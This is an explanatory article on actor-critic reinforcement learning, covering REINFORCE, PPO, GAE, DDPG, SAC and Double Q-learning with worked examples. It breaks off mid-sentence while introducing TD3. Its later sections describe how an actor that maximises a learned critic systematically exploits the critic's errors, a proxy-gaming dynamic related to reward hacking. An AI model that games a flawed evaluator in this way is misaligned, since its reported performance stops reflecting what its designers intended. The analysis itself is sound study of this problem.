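# Actor-critic reinforcement learning and the actor as an optimising agent

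## How an actor-critic system learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries an action, receives a number, called the reward, that scores what happened, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Actor-critic methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that train two functions together. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. Engineers use these methods to control robots, play games and train language models. AI safety researchers ask whether an actor trained in this way ends up pursuing a goal of its own, and whether that goal is the one its designers intended.

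### States, rewards and values

A classic test problem is a pole hinged to a cart. The program has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here means the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Each push is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The actor is a policy that training can adjust. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights.

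Policies involve probabilities partly so that the program tries different actions and can find out which are better. In some problems, the best policy is itself random. One example is a corridor of three cells with an exit at the right-hand end and a reward of −1 for every step. The controls are reversed in the middle cell, and the program cannot tell the cells apart. Choosing right 95% of the time gives an average total reward below −44, and choosing left 95% of the time gives one below −82. The best policy chooses right about 59% of the time, for an average of about −11.6.

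The training process issues a *reward* after each step. For the pole, a designer might choose 1 for every step on which the pole is still up and 0 once it falls. What the program should maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps after the first reward adds about 0.35 to the return.

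The state-value function Vπ(s) is the average return from state s if the actor follows policy π. The action-value function Qπ(s,a) is the average return if the actor first takes action a in state s and then follows π. The *advantage* of an action, Qπ(s,a) − Vπ(s), is how much better it is than the actor's average choice in the same state. An action can have a low value but a high advantage if the actor's other likely actions in that state are much worse.

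These values depend on the policy being followed, so the same tilt of the pole has a much higher value under a skilled actor than under a clumsy one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes prediction, estimating the expected return of a fixed policy, from control, finding the policy with the highest expected return. In an actor-critic system, the critic handles prediction and the actor handles control. Both learn at the same time, so the policy the critic evaluates keeps changing.

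### What a critic adds

An actor can learn without a critic. The best-known method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It runs a whole episode, adds up the rewards that followed each action to get that action's return, and raises the action's probability in proportion to the return. Averaged over many episodes, these updates move the actor towards higher reward.

Comparing actions by their returns can take a large number of episodes. Suppose that an episode lasts 100 steps and that each reward varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The undiscounted return then has a standard deviation of 10. If one opening action is better than another by 1 unit of return, the program needs about 800 episodes with each action before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Almost all of the noise comes from random variation in later rewards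 that has nothing to do with the opening action.

In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis describe a second drawback of actor-only methods. Each time the policy changes, an actor-only method estimates a new direction of improvement without using its earlier estimates, so it accumulates no knowledge. They also describe methods that learn only a value function and derive the policy from it. Such a method may approximate the values well and still give no reliable guarantee about the resulting policy. Actor-critic methods aim to combine the strengths of both approaches.

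A learned value estimate can help the actor in two ways. The milder one is to subtract it from the return. If all rewards are positive, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every action it tries, and good actions become more likely than bad ones only because they get a bigger push. Subtracting V(s) first raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. This does not bias the update. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and any quantity that is the same for all actions, called a baseline, cancels out on average.

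The second way is to use the critic's prediction in place of the rest of the return, without waiting for the actual rewards. Some textbooks reserve the word "critic" for value estimates used this way and would not count REINFORCE with a baseline as an actor-critic method, though common usage is looser.

### The one-step algorithm

The simplest actor-critic algorithm learns after every single step:

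1. In state s, draw an action a from the actor's probabilities and carry it out.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Compute the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is now the critic's estimate and not the true value. If the episode has ended, V(s′) is 0.
4. Move the critic's estimate V(s) a small step in the direction of δ.
5. Change the actor's parameters so that action a becomes more probable in state s if δ is positive and less probable if δ is negative, by an amount proportional to δ.

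δ is usually called the temporal-difference error because it compares two predictions made at different times. Before the step, the critic's estimate is V(s). After the step, the reward r is known and the critic has a new estimate of what remains, so r + γV(s′) is a slightly better informed estimate of the same quantity. The actor's update is θ ← θ + αδ∇ln π(a|s), where θ is the actor's parameters, α is the step size, and the gradient ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely.

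Some numbers make this easier to follow. Let the critic's estimates be V(s) = 2 and V(s′) = 3, let the reward be 1 and let γ be 0.9. Then

δ = 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7.

With a step size of 0.1, a critic that stores its estimates in a table raises V(s) from 2 to 2.17. Suppose the actor has two actions, left and right, and stores a number called a preference for each. A softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities by raising e to the power of each preference and dividing by the total. Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%, and the actor has just gone right. For a softmax, the gradient for the action taken is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.5 here, and the gradient for the other action is the negative of its probability, which is −0.5. The preference for right therefore rises by 0.1 × 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.085, and the preference for left falls by the same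 amount. The probability of going right is now about 54%.

If V(s′) had been 0.5, the error would have been 1 + 0.45 − 2 = −0.55, and the probability of going right would have dropped to a little under 49%, even though the reward was still 1. A positive reward can make an action less likely if the critic had predicted a higher return.

The error also works as an estimate of the advantage. Suppose that going right in state s is worth 3.7 (the reward of 1 plus 0.9 × 3) and going left is worth 0.3. An actor that picks each half the time gets 2 on average, so the critic's starting estimate was correct, and the advantage of going right was 1.7, the same as δ. The actor now goes right 54% of the time, which makes the state worth about 2.14, so the old estimate of 2 would be too low even though the environment hasn't changed.

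Every change to the actor changes the quantity that the critic has to estimate. Konda and Tsitsiklis dealt with this by making the actor learn more slowly. In their algorithms, the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's shrinks towards zero, so the actor is almost stationary relative to the critic. They proved that the actor then approaches a point where no small change to its parameters would improve performance. In practice this is usually a local optimum, and not necessarily the best policy overall. The full guarantee holds for a critic that in effect learns from long runs of observed outcomes. The guarantee is weaker for critics that rely on their own predictions, although Konda and Tsitsiklis expected these to do better in practice because their estimates vary less. The proof covers critics that compute a weighted sum of given features, but not neural-network critics that learn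 their own features.

### Learning from estimates, old data and no model

In the worked update, the critic moved V(s) towards a target of 3.7. Only 1 unit of that was reward the system had received, and the other 2.7 came from the critic's own estimate for the next state. Training a value estimate towards a target that itself contains a value estimate is called *bootstrapping*. It reduces noise, because one step involves much less chance than a hundred, but it also lets errors spread. If V(s′) is wrong, the error passes into V(s), from there into the states that lead to s, and through δ into the actor. This matters most when the critic predicts more reward than the actor will obtain, which is called overestimation.

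An algorithm can also wait for several rewards, such as two or ten, before it uses the critic to estimate the rest, or it can take a weighted average over many such waiting times. The longer it waits, the less the result depends on the critic and the more noise it contains. Experiments on small control problems generally favour intermediate waiting times.

Actor-critic algorithms also differ in where their data come from. The one-step algorithm is *on-policy*: it learns about the actor from actions that the same actor has just taken. Once the actor changes, earlier experience reflects an outdated policy, and the simplest option is to discard it. *Off-policy* methods learn about one policy from data that another produced, such as an older version of the actor or a human operator, and can use the same experience many times. They have to account for the difference between the two policies. One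 way is to reweight the data. If the actor now goes right with probability 54% and did so with probability 50% when the data were recorded, each recorded move to the right counts 1.08 times. Another is to train a Q-type critic, which takes the action as an input and can therefore learn from actions that the present actor would rarely choose. Among widely used algorithms, PPO is on-policy, while DDPG and SAC are off-policy. Reusing data reduces the need for new data, but combining off-policy data with bootstrapping and an approximate value function can make the value estimates grow without limit.

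The one-step algorithm is *model-free*. It takes an action and observes the next state, s′, without predicting it. A *model-based* method uses a given or learned model of the environment, which provides the probability of each next state after each action and the resulting reward. The method can use this model to work out the consequences of actions without taking them. As Rawat explains, classical dynamic programming needs these probabilities in advance and updates every state in each sweep, while reinforcement learning uses sampled transitions and updates only the current state. As a result, reinforcement learning converges more slowly and has weaker guarantees. The critic estimates how well things will go as a single number, but it isn't a model in this sense because it doesn't predict what will happen. The term "model-free" describes what the designers built in, so it leaves open what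 a trained network computes internally.

### Early history

One of the earliest actor-critic systems, described in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983), balanced the pole on its cart with two simple neuron-like units. One unit held the control rule. The other, called the adaptive critic, received a signal only on failure, when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track, and learned to turn it into an evaluation at every moment. It learned from the difference between successive evaluations, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program had in 1959. In the 1990s most researchers worked instead on methods that learn action values and have no separate actor. One obstacle to learning with an actor was that changing the actor also changes which states it meets, in a way that depends on the unknown environment.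 *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, showed how to avoid this problem with what is now called the policy gradient theorem. The slope of performance with respect to the actor's parameters is proportional to Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ Qπ(s,a) ∇π(a|s), where μ(s) is the share of time that the actor spends in state s. The formula has no term for how μ would change, so a program can estimate the slope from ordinary experience with the help of an approximate critic. Konda and Tsitsiklis independently reached similar ideas in a paper in the same conference proceedings, published in 2000.

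### Reward, value estimate and learned behaviour

The reward, the critic's output and the actor's learned behaviour are easy to confuse. The reward is a number that the training process issues. The critic's output is a prediction of future rewards, and it can be wrong. The actor's learned behaviour is what the actor does as a result of many small training updates.

Confusing the first two is a common mistake, and Bista (2026) puts it first in a list of practical pitfalls in *Reinforcement Learning*. In the worked update, the reward was 1 and the critic's estimates were 2 and 3. Even if the estimate of 3 was wrong, the actor still became more likely to go right, because the critic rated that action highly, whatever reward it would bring in the long run.

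The one-step algorithm uses the reward to compute δ, and δ to change the actor's parameters, but the actor does not normally receive either number as an input. After training, an engineer can usually delete the critic and switch off the reward, and the actor will keep pushing the cart as before. The training procedure alone therefore does not show that the actor is trying to obtain reward or a favourable evaluation from the critic.

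High reward in training also doesn't determine what the actor will do elsewhere. Two actors might both keep the pole up through every short training episode, one holding the cart still and the other letting it drift slowly to the right. They would collect identical rewards, and a perfect critic would give them identical values, but in a longer episode the second would run off the end of the track.

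## Three ways an actor depends on its critic

Only some actor-critic designs literally make the actor an optimiser of the critic, though descriptions of these systems often use that phrase. In A2C and PPO, the critic mainly supplies a point of comparison for rewards the actor has collected. In DDPG and SAC, training adjusts the actor to maximise the critic's output, and the reward never enters the actor's update directly. A system can also keep its critic after training and use it to choose among candidate actions when acting.

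### The critic as a baseline

A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) both estimate the direction of improvement by averaging ∇ln π(a|s) × Â over a batch of recorded steps, where Â is an estimate of the advantage of the action taken. The simplest estimate is the return minus the critic's value for the state, G − V(s). Averaging the subtracted part over the actor's own action probabilities in any one state proves that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, however wrong V is:

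Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s) V(s) = V(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = V(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity ∇ln π = ∇π/π, and V(s) can be taken out of the sum because it is the same for every action. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Since the result holds in each state, it also holds on average across states. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version in which the baseline can be any function of the current state and of earlier states and actions. The baseline can't depend on the current action, because it could then no longer be taken out of the sum.

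Suppose an actor goes right 70% of the time and the critic supplies a badly wrong baseline of 100. For a softmax actor, the gradient for the "right" preference is 0.3 after going right and −0.7 after going left. Subtracting 100 adds −30 to the update after going right and +70 after going left. These changes average to zero, since 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × 70 = 0. The bad baseline makes individual updates vary widely, so the actor needs much more data to learn, but it doesn't change the average update.

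### How critic errors enter the advantage

Most algorithms also let the critic stand in for some of the later rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues control how much with a method called generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

Â = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ is the one-step algorithm's error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only δₜ remains. At λ = 1 each later value estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, leaving the return minus V(sₜ).

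The same algebra shows where the critic's mistakes go. Let e(s) be the critic's error in state s, meaning its estimate minus the true value. The resulting error in the advantage estimate is

−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[e(sₜ₊₁) + γλe(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²e(sₜ₊₃) + …].

The baseline proof shows that the term −e(sₜ) leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The bracket contains the critic's errors on states that the action led to, so it can favour one action over another. If γ is 0.99 and the critic overestimates the next state's value by 10, that error adds 9.9 to the advantage at λ = 0, about 0.5 at λ = 0.95 and nothing at λ = 1.

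In experiments by Schulman and colleagues, the best values of λ were usually slightly below 1, from 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and from 0.96 to 0.99 for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Setting λ = 0 produced too much bias and poor performance. They also updated the actor before the critic, because if the critic first fitted the new batch perfectly, every δ would be 0 and the actor would have nothing to learn from.

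Some critic error usually enters the advantage estimate even at λ = 1. A2C runs the actor for a fixed number of steps, often far fewer than a whole episode, and uses the critic to estimate the return after the cut-off. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of cut-off with GAE. At λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, an error in the final state's value enters the estimate for the last action with a weight of 0.99, and for an action 100 steps earlier with a weight of about 0.36.

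PPO's own contribution is a limit on how far one batch can move the actor. It reuses each batch for several rounds of updates, and at each round it computes the ratio between an action's present probability and its probability when the actor took it. The objective is the average of

min(ratio × Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â),

where the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 50% and a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability passes 60%. Taking the minimum means that the objective ignores a large change only when the change would look like an improvement. On seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues scored this version at 0.82 and a version without any limit at −0.39. Clipping restrains the effect of a bad batch of advantage estimates,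 but a critic that makes the same mistake in batch after batch can still carry the actor a long way.

The critic can also affect a PPO actor through shared layers. If the actor and critic are parts of one network, PPO adds the critic's squared error to the objective, so training the critic also changes the actor. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO as using a learned value function with GAE. GRPO, a relative of PPO for language models, replaces that function with the average score of a group of answers.

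### The critic as the objective

Q-learning, an older method without a separate actor, learns a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. This is easy when there are only a few actions, but a robot arm's motors accept any torque within a range, so finding the best torque would require an optimisation at every time step. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) judged this too slow with large networks. Limiting each joint to three settings would still give a seven-joint arm 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. Their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), instead trains an actor to output a high-value action directly.

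The actor in DDPG is deterministic, so a function μ(s) gives a single action for each state. Training raises the average of Q(s, μ(s)) over states from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. The chain rule gives the direction in which to change the actor's parameters θ:

∇θ Q(s, μ(s)) = ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇θ μ(s), where a = μ(s).

The first factor is the rate at which the critic's score changes with the action, and the second is the rate at which the action changes with the actor's parameters. Suppose the critic's score is 4 − (a − 3)², where a is the action, and the actor multiplies the state by its only parameter. With a state of 2 and a parameter of 1, the action is 2 and the score is 3. The score rises by 2 per unit of action and the action by 2 per unit of the parameter, so the gradient is their product, 4. A step size of 0.05 raises the parameter to 1.2, the action to 2.4 and the score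 to 3.64. The calculation doesn't use the reward, so the actor moves towards an action of 3 even if that action is in fact terrible.

DDPG trains its actor to maximise the critic's score, as is commonly said. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) writes the actor's loss as the negative of the critic's average score, and *Directed Information* (2026) describes training as alternating between improving the critic's estimate and training the actor to maximise it. The reward affects the actor only through the critic, which learns from the target r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)). Q′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor, called target networks. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG learned very poorly in many environments without target networks. With them, it solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks using the same settings for every task.

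In 2014, David Silver and colleagues proved that the chain-rule formula gives the gradient of the actor's real performance if Q contains the true action values. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) explains that, for many random policies, the ordinary policy gradient approaches the same formula as their randomness shrinks to zero. The guarantee about real performance is lost with a learned critic, and *ACE* (2018) notes that DDPG is not guaranteed to improve the policy. Even a critic with fairly accurate scores can mislead the actor, because the update uses the slope of the scores, which can have a large error when the scores themselves have only a small one. The 2015 paper on GAE raised the related objection that an actor learning from a Q-type critic has no setting like λ to bring in more of the actual rewards. The paper accepted that DDPG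 worked when well tuned, but noted that DDPG had been tested on problems with far fewer dimensions than those used to test GAE.

SAC (soft actor-critic) keeps the gradient through the critic and adds a bonus for randomness. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, measure randomness by the entropy H = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which is 0 for an actor that always takes the same action and highest for one that chooses evenly. SAC maximises the sum of r + αH over time, where the *temperature* α sets the weight of the entropy. In each state, the actor's loss is the average of α ln π(a|s) − Q(s,a). At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot lower the loss, so Q(s,a) − α ln π(a|s) must be equal for all actions. This makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). Higher-scoring actions are more likely, and actions with nearly equal scores get nearly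 equal probabilities.

With continuous actions, the actor usually can't match that distribution exactly. It outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and training brings that curve as close to the ideal distribution as it can. SAC computes each action from the state and a separately drawn random number, so the action is again a smooth function of the actor's parameters and the critic's slope can be used to update them. The critic's estimates include future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards, so even a perfect SAC critic does not predict the return alone. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation, as does TD3, an improved version of DDPG.

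In tests by Haarnoja and colleagues, DDPG made no progress on a four-legged robot or on either of two humanoids, while SAC learned all three tasks. A deterministic variant of SAC gave far less consistent results from one run to the next. The original SAC was sensitive to the scale of the reward, because small rewards left the actor choosing almost at random and large ones made it settle too early. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced automatic adjustment of α to hold the entropy near a target, which largely removed this problem. As α approaches 0, the objective approaches the ordinary return.

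### The critic as a judge of candidate actions

In the remaining design, the system generates several candidate actions at each step, the critic scores them, and the system takes the one with the highest score. The candidates might come from an actor, from random sampling or from a search. MuZero and TD-MPC2 combine this kind of scoring with a learned model that predicts what each action would lead to. A system has this design if its critic helps choose each action, however the actor was trained.

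### One wrong estimate in each design

Suppose an actor must choose between action A, with a true value of 5, and action B, with a true value of 1. The critic scores A correctly but scores B at 10.

A2C and PPO use a critic that values states, so in this example each of two actions leads to a different second state, with no immediate reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 5 in the first of these states and 1 in the other. The critic values them at 5 and 10 respectively, and the starting state at 7.5. The actor initially chooses each action half the time, its step size is 0.1, and there is no discounting.

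At λ = 1, the advantage estimates are 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 for A and 1 − 7.5 = −6.5 for B. Both are negative, but B's is lower, so the preference for A rises by 0.1 per update on average. A correct baseline of 3 would have given estimates of 2 and −2 and the same average rise. At λ = 0, the estimates are −2.5 for A and 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 for B, so the actor shifts towards B. For λ between 0 and 1, B's estimate is 2.5 − 9λ, which falls below A's −2.5 once λ exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. At λ = 0.95, the actor moves towards A from the start.

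Trying B also corrects the critic. When the reward of 1 arrives, the critic's error is 1 − 10 = −9, and with a step size of 0.1 its estimate drops from 10 to 9.1. After eight tries the estimate is about 4.9, which is below the 5 for A, so even the actor with λ = 0 switches back to A.

DDPG needs actions on a continuous scale, so let A be 0 and B be 1, with the critic's score rising from 5 at A to 10 at B at a constant slope of 5. An actor that starts near A moves all the way to B, and it can do so using only old data, before the system has ever tried B. SAC, choosing between only the two actions, ends up taking B 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 5.

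Once the system tries B, the reward of 1 goes into the replay buffer, and the critic can learn from that record repeatedly. If each update changes only the score for B, eight updates again bring it below 5. The scores then slope down towards B, and the DDPG actor moves back to A. Because this actor follows the local slope, it may not find the critic's highest score. If the scores had dipped between A and B, an actor starting at A would have stayed there, and the critic's mistake about B would not have affected it.

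A system that uses the critic as a judge takes B immediately if B is among the candidates, even if its actor strongly favours A. If the critic keeps learning with the same step size, the system switches to A after eight tries. If the engineers have frozen the critic, the system takes B every time.

A2C, PPO, DDPG and SAC can all run without the critic after training. Lillicrap and colleagues tested the DDPG actor alone, without the random noise added for exploration. Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC by taking the mean of the actor's bell curve, which generally brought a higher return. But the critic's influence on the actor remains after the critic is deleted. If training stops while the actor still favours B, the actor will keep choosing B, whatever rewards follow.

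### Actor and critic as players in a game

In the example, the critic changed only when new rewards came in, but a critic must also keep up with a changing actor. To isolate the effect of such moving targets on a network, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, trained an image classifier and reshuffled its labels every 20 epochs. More of its neurons went inactive and its internal features became less varied than with fixed labels.

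*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) treats actor and critic as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The actor adjusts its parameters θ to maximise J(θ, w), the critic's average score for the actor's choices, and the critic adjusts its parameters w to minimise L(θ, w), its squared error. Ordinary training updates θ as if w would stay fixed. When the actor leads, its update instead follows the gradient of J(θ, w*(θ)), where w*(θ) is the critic that best fits that actor. This gradient has an extra term for how the best-fitting critic changes with the actor.

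Their simplest example has one step. The action is a number θ between −1 and 1, and the reward is −θ²/5, so the best action is 0. The critic scores the action as wθ, where w is the critic's only parameter. At θ = 0.5 and w = 0.5, the critic predicts 0.25 although the true reward is −0.05, and the ordinary update raises θ because w is positive. As the critic learns, w turns negative and the actor reverses. The pair circles around 0 many times before settling there. The best-fitting critic for any given action has w = −θ/5, which makes its score −θ²/5, the true reward. An actor that leads accounts for this fit, so in this example it climbs the true reward even though its payoff contains only the critic's score.

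Zheng and colleagues added the extra term to three algorithms (a basic actor-critic, DDPG and SAC) and tested them on simulated control tasks. On the cart and pole, the basic algorithm with the extra term and one critic update per actor update did better than the ordinary version with 80 critic updates per actor update. DDPG with a leading actor improved clearly on all four of its tasks. SAC gained little, and they think this is because its entropy bonus already damps the cycles. They also tried DDPG and SAC with the critic as leader, so that the actor makes the best reply to the critic's scores. This version is the closest to Q-learning and to the idea of an actor that optimises its critic, and it did worse than the one with a leading actor. The method has to invert an approximate matrix of the follower's second derivatives, and the convergence proof applies only near an equilibrium that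 is already stable.

### The designs compared

| Design | What the actor learns from | Where critic error enters | Does deployment need the critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Full return minus V(s) | Adds noise, with no effect on the average update | No |
| A2C | Rewards up to a cut-off, plus the critic's value there, minus V(s) | The value at the cut-off | No |
| PPO with GAE | Advantage estimates, with a limit on the change per batch | Values of later states, more strongly as λ falls, and the value at the cut-off | No |
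| DDPG | Slope of Q at the actor's own action | Directly, through a wrong slope | No |
| SAC | Slope of the lower of two Q estimates, plus an entropy bonus | Directly, though the entropy bonus spreads the actor's choices | No |
| Critic as judge | Any of the above, or no actor at all | The choice of action at every step, as well as any training | Yes |

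## Why maximising a learned value estimate finds its errors

The examples in the previous section assumed that the critic had overrated one particular action. But even if a critic's errors are random, as often too low as too high, a system that picks the highest-scoring action will tend to pick one that the critic has overrated.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose that ten actions are all worth 0, and that the critic's score for each one contains an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. The highest score is below 0 only if all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. If the system takes the action with the highest score, the critic predicts a value of about 1.54 on average for an action that is worth 0.

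A short proof covers unbiased estimates of any kind. Let Q(a) be the true value of action a and Q̂(a) the estimate, which equals Q(a) on average. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any given action, so its average is at least Q(a). This holds for every action, including the best one, and therefore

E[maxₐ Q̂(a)] ≥ maxₐ Q(a).

The two sides are equal only if the best action always gets the highest estimate.

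With the same bell-curve errors, the average overestimate is 0.56 for two equally good actions, 0.85 for three and 2.51 for a hundred. It doubles if the errors double in size, and almost disappears if one action is clearly better. For two actions whose true values differ by 3, it is about 0.01.

An error shared by all the actions doesn't affect which one is chosen, because adding 5 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But errors don't have to be independent to cause trouble. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if m equally good actions have errors that sum to exactly 0 and an average squared error of C, the highest score is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is at least 1/3.

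The same problem affects a company that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one that looks best. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler (2007) kept when they corrected some of the paper's simulation figures. Their remedy is to adjust each estimate using Bayesian statistics. If true values vary around 0 as widely as the errors do, the best guess for a project with an estimate of 2 is 1. After this adjustment, the chosen project is worth, on average, what the company expects, provided that the company's assumptions about the spread of true values and errors are right.

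### How bootstrapping compounds the error

A critic that bootstraps from the highest next-state estimate adds a new overestimate at every update to those already in its value estimates, whereas a company makes its choice only once.

Take a system in which every reward is 0, every state offers ten actions, and γ is 0.9. If the stored values start out correct, the first round of updates, or backup, sets them to 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.38 on average. The next backup starts from values that are already 1.38 too high and adds another 1.54 before discounting, which gives 0.9 × (1.38 + 1.54) = 2.63. After ten backups the bias is about 9. It stops growing when a backup returns the same bias b that went in:

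b = 0.9 × (b + 1.54), so b = 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.9.

At γ = 0.99 the same calculation gives about 152.

These figures describe a bad case. The calculation assumes that all ten actions are equally good in every state and that each backup adds new, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. It also assumes that earlier noise averages out, leaving only its bias. If the system stores its values in a table and has plenty of data, the errors shrink, and so does the bias. A neural network's errors usually persist, but they tend to be similar for similar actions, which reduces the bias.

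Thrun and Schwartz (1993) were the first to analyse this problem in reinforcement learning, in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied Q-learning with n equally good actions and errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε, and found an average overestimate of γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) per update. To see when this would ruin the policy, they considered a task with a single reward of 1 at a goal. The correct values fall by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, so neighbouring values far from the goal are nearly equal, and a small overestimate can reverse their order. In the worst case they considered, with a path of 60 steps and five actions, learning should fail once ε exceeds about 0.009.

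Thrun and Schwartz then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Even their best method failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one type of neural network, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no correct value could exceed 1. Among other changes, they suggested using more of the actual rewards in each update, as generalised advantage estimation does when λ is close to 1.

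### Separating the choice from the evaluation

The overestimate arises because the same error that makes an action look best also enters its predicted value. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, each trained on different experience. To update A, the algorithm finds the action with the highest estimate in A and uses B's estimate of that action's value. B's errors are independent of this selection, so its estimate for the selected action is correct on average. With ten equally good actions, this removes the bias of 1.54.

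This method can underestimate instead. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and both sets of estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the higher of the two scores from one set gives 1.20 on average, 0.20 too high. With two sets, the action with the higher score in A is the worse one 24% of the time, so its score in B averages 0.76, 0.24 too low.

van Hasselt tested both algorithms on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away. A one-dollar bet loses about 5 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, ordinary Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different step-size schedule brought this down to about $9.60. Double Q-learning got close to the correct values much sooner.

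By 2015, DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses deep neural networks, was playing Atari video games. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared its predictions with the returns it then collected and found overestimation in all 49 games they tested. The games are deterministic, so random rewards could not have caused the errors. To reduce the overestimation, they developed Double DQN, which chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy that DQN already keeps as a target network. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where a random player scores 0% and a human tester 100%.

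The link between overestimation and bad play was clearest on Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where DQN's scores dropped just as its value estimates rose sharply. But DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating the value of its position, and Double DQN did much worse than DQN on Centipede.

Double DQN takes its second estimate from an older copy of the same network, which is a poor substitute for an independent estimate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two action-value functions, as the 2010 Double Q-learning algorithm had done. This method reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and outperformed it on 47 of 57 Atari games.

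### Gradient ascent is enough

DDPG's actor follows the critic's gradient rather than picking the highest-scoring action from a list, but this still produces the same bias.

Suppose every action is truly worth 0, but the critic's scores have a random slope around the actor's current action. In each dimension of the action, the slope has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training moves the action by 0.1 in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The predicted gain averages about 0.08 if the action controls one motor and about 0.26 if it controls seven, though the true gain is 0 in both cases. The critic's errors average 0 in any fixed direction, but the predicted gain is positive because training chooses the direction in which those errors raise the score fastest.

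Gradient ascent follows the slope of the critic's value estimate, which is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the critic's error. The actor can therefore exploit these errors without intending to and without any representation of the critic.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a general version of this result. They compared two actors that start out identical and take a small step of equal length, one along the critic's slope and the other along the slope of the true values. Call them C and T. The argument runs as follows:

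1. The critic scores C at least as highly as T, because C moved in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest.
2. By assumption, the critic's average score for T is no lower than T's true value.
3. T's true value is at least as high as C's, because T moved in the direction that raises the true value fastest.

The critic's score for C is therefore at least as high as C's true value. The overestimate from one step may be tiny but can build up over many steps. The overrated action also feeds into the critic's next targets, creating a feedback loop.

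Fujimoto and colleagues measured the bias by training DDPG on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. At intervals they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average return from 1,000 episodes under the current actor. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots. An actor-critic version of Double DQN hardly helped, because the actor changes slowly and the current and older critics were too similar to correct the bias.

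### What TD3 changed

Their own algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), makes three changes to DDPG. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target for both:

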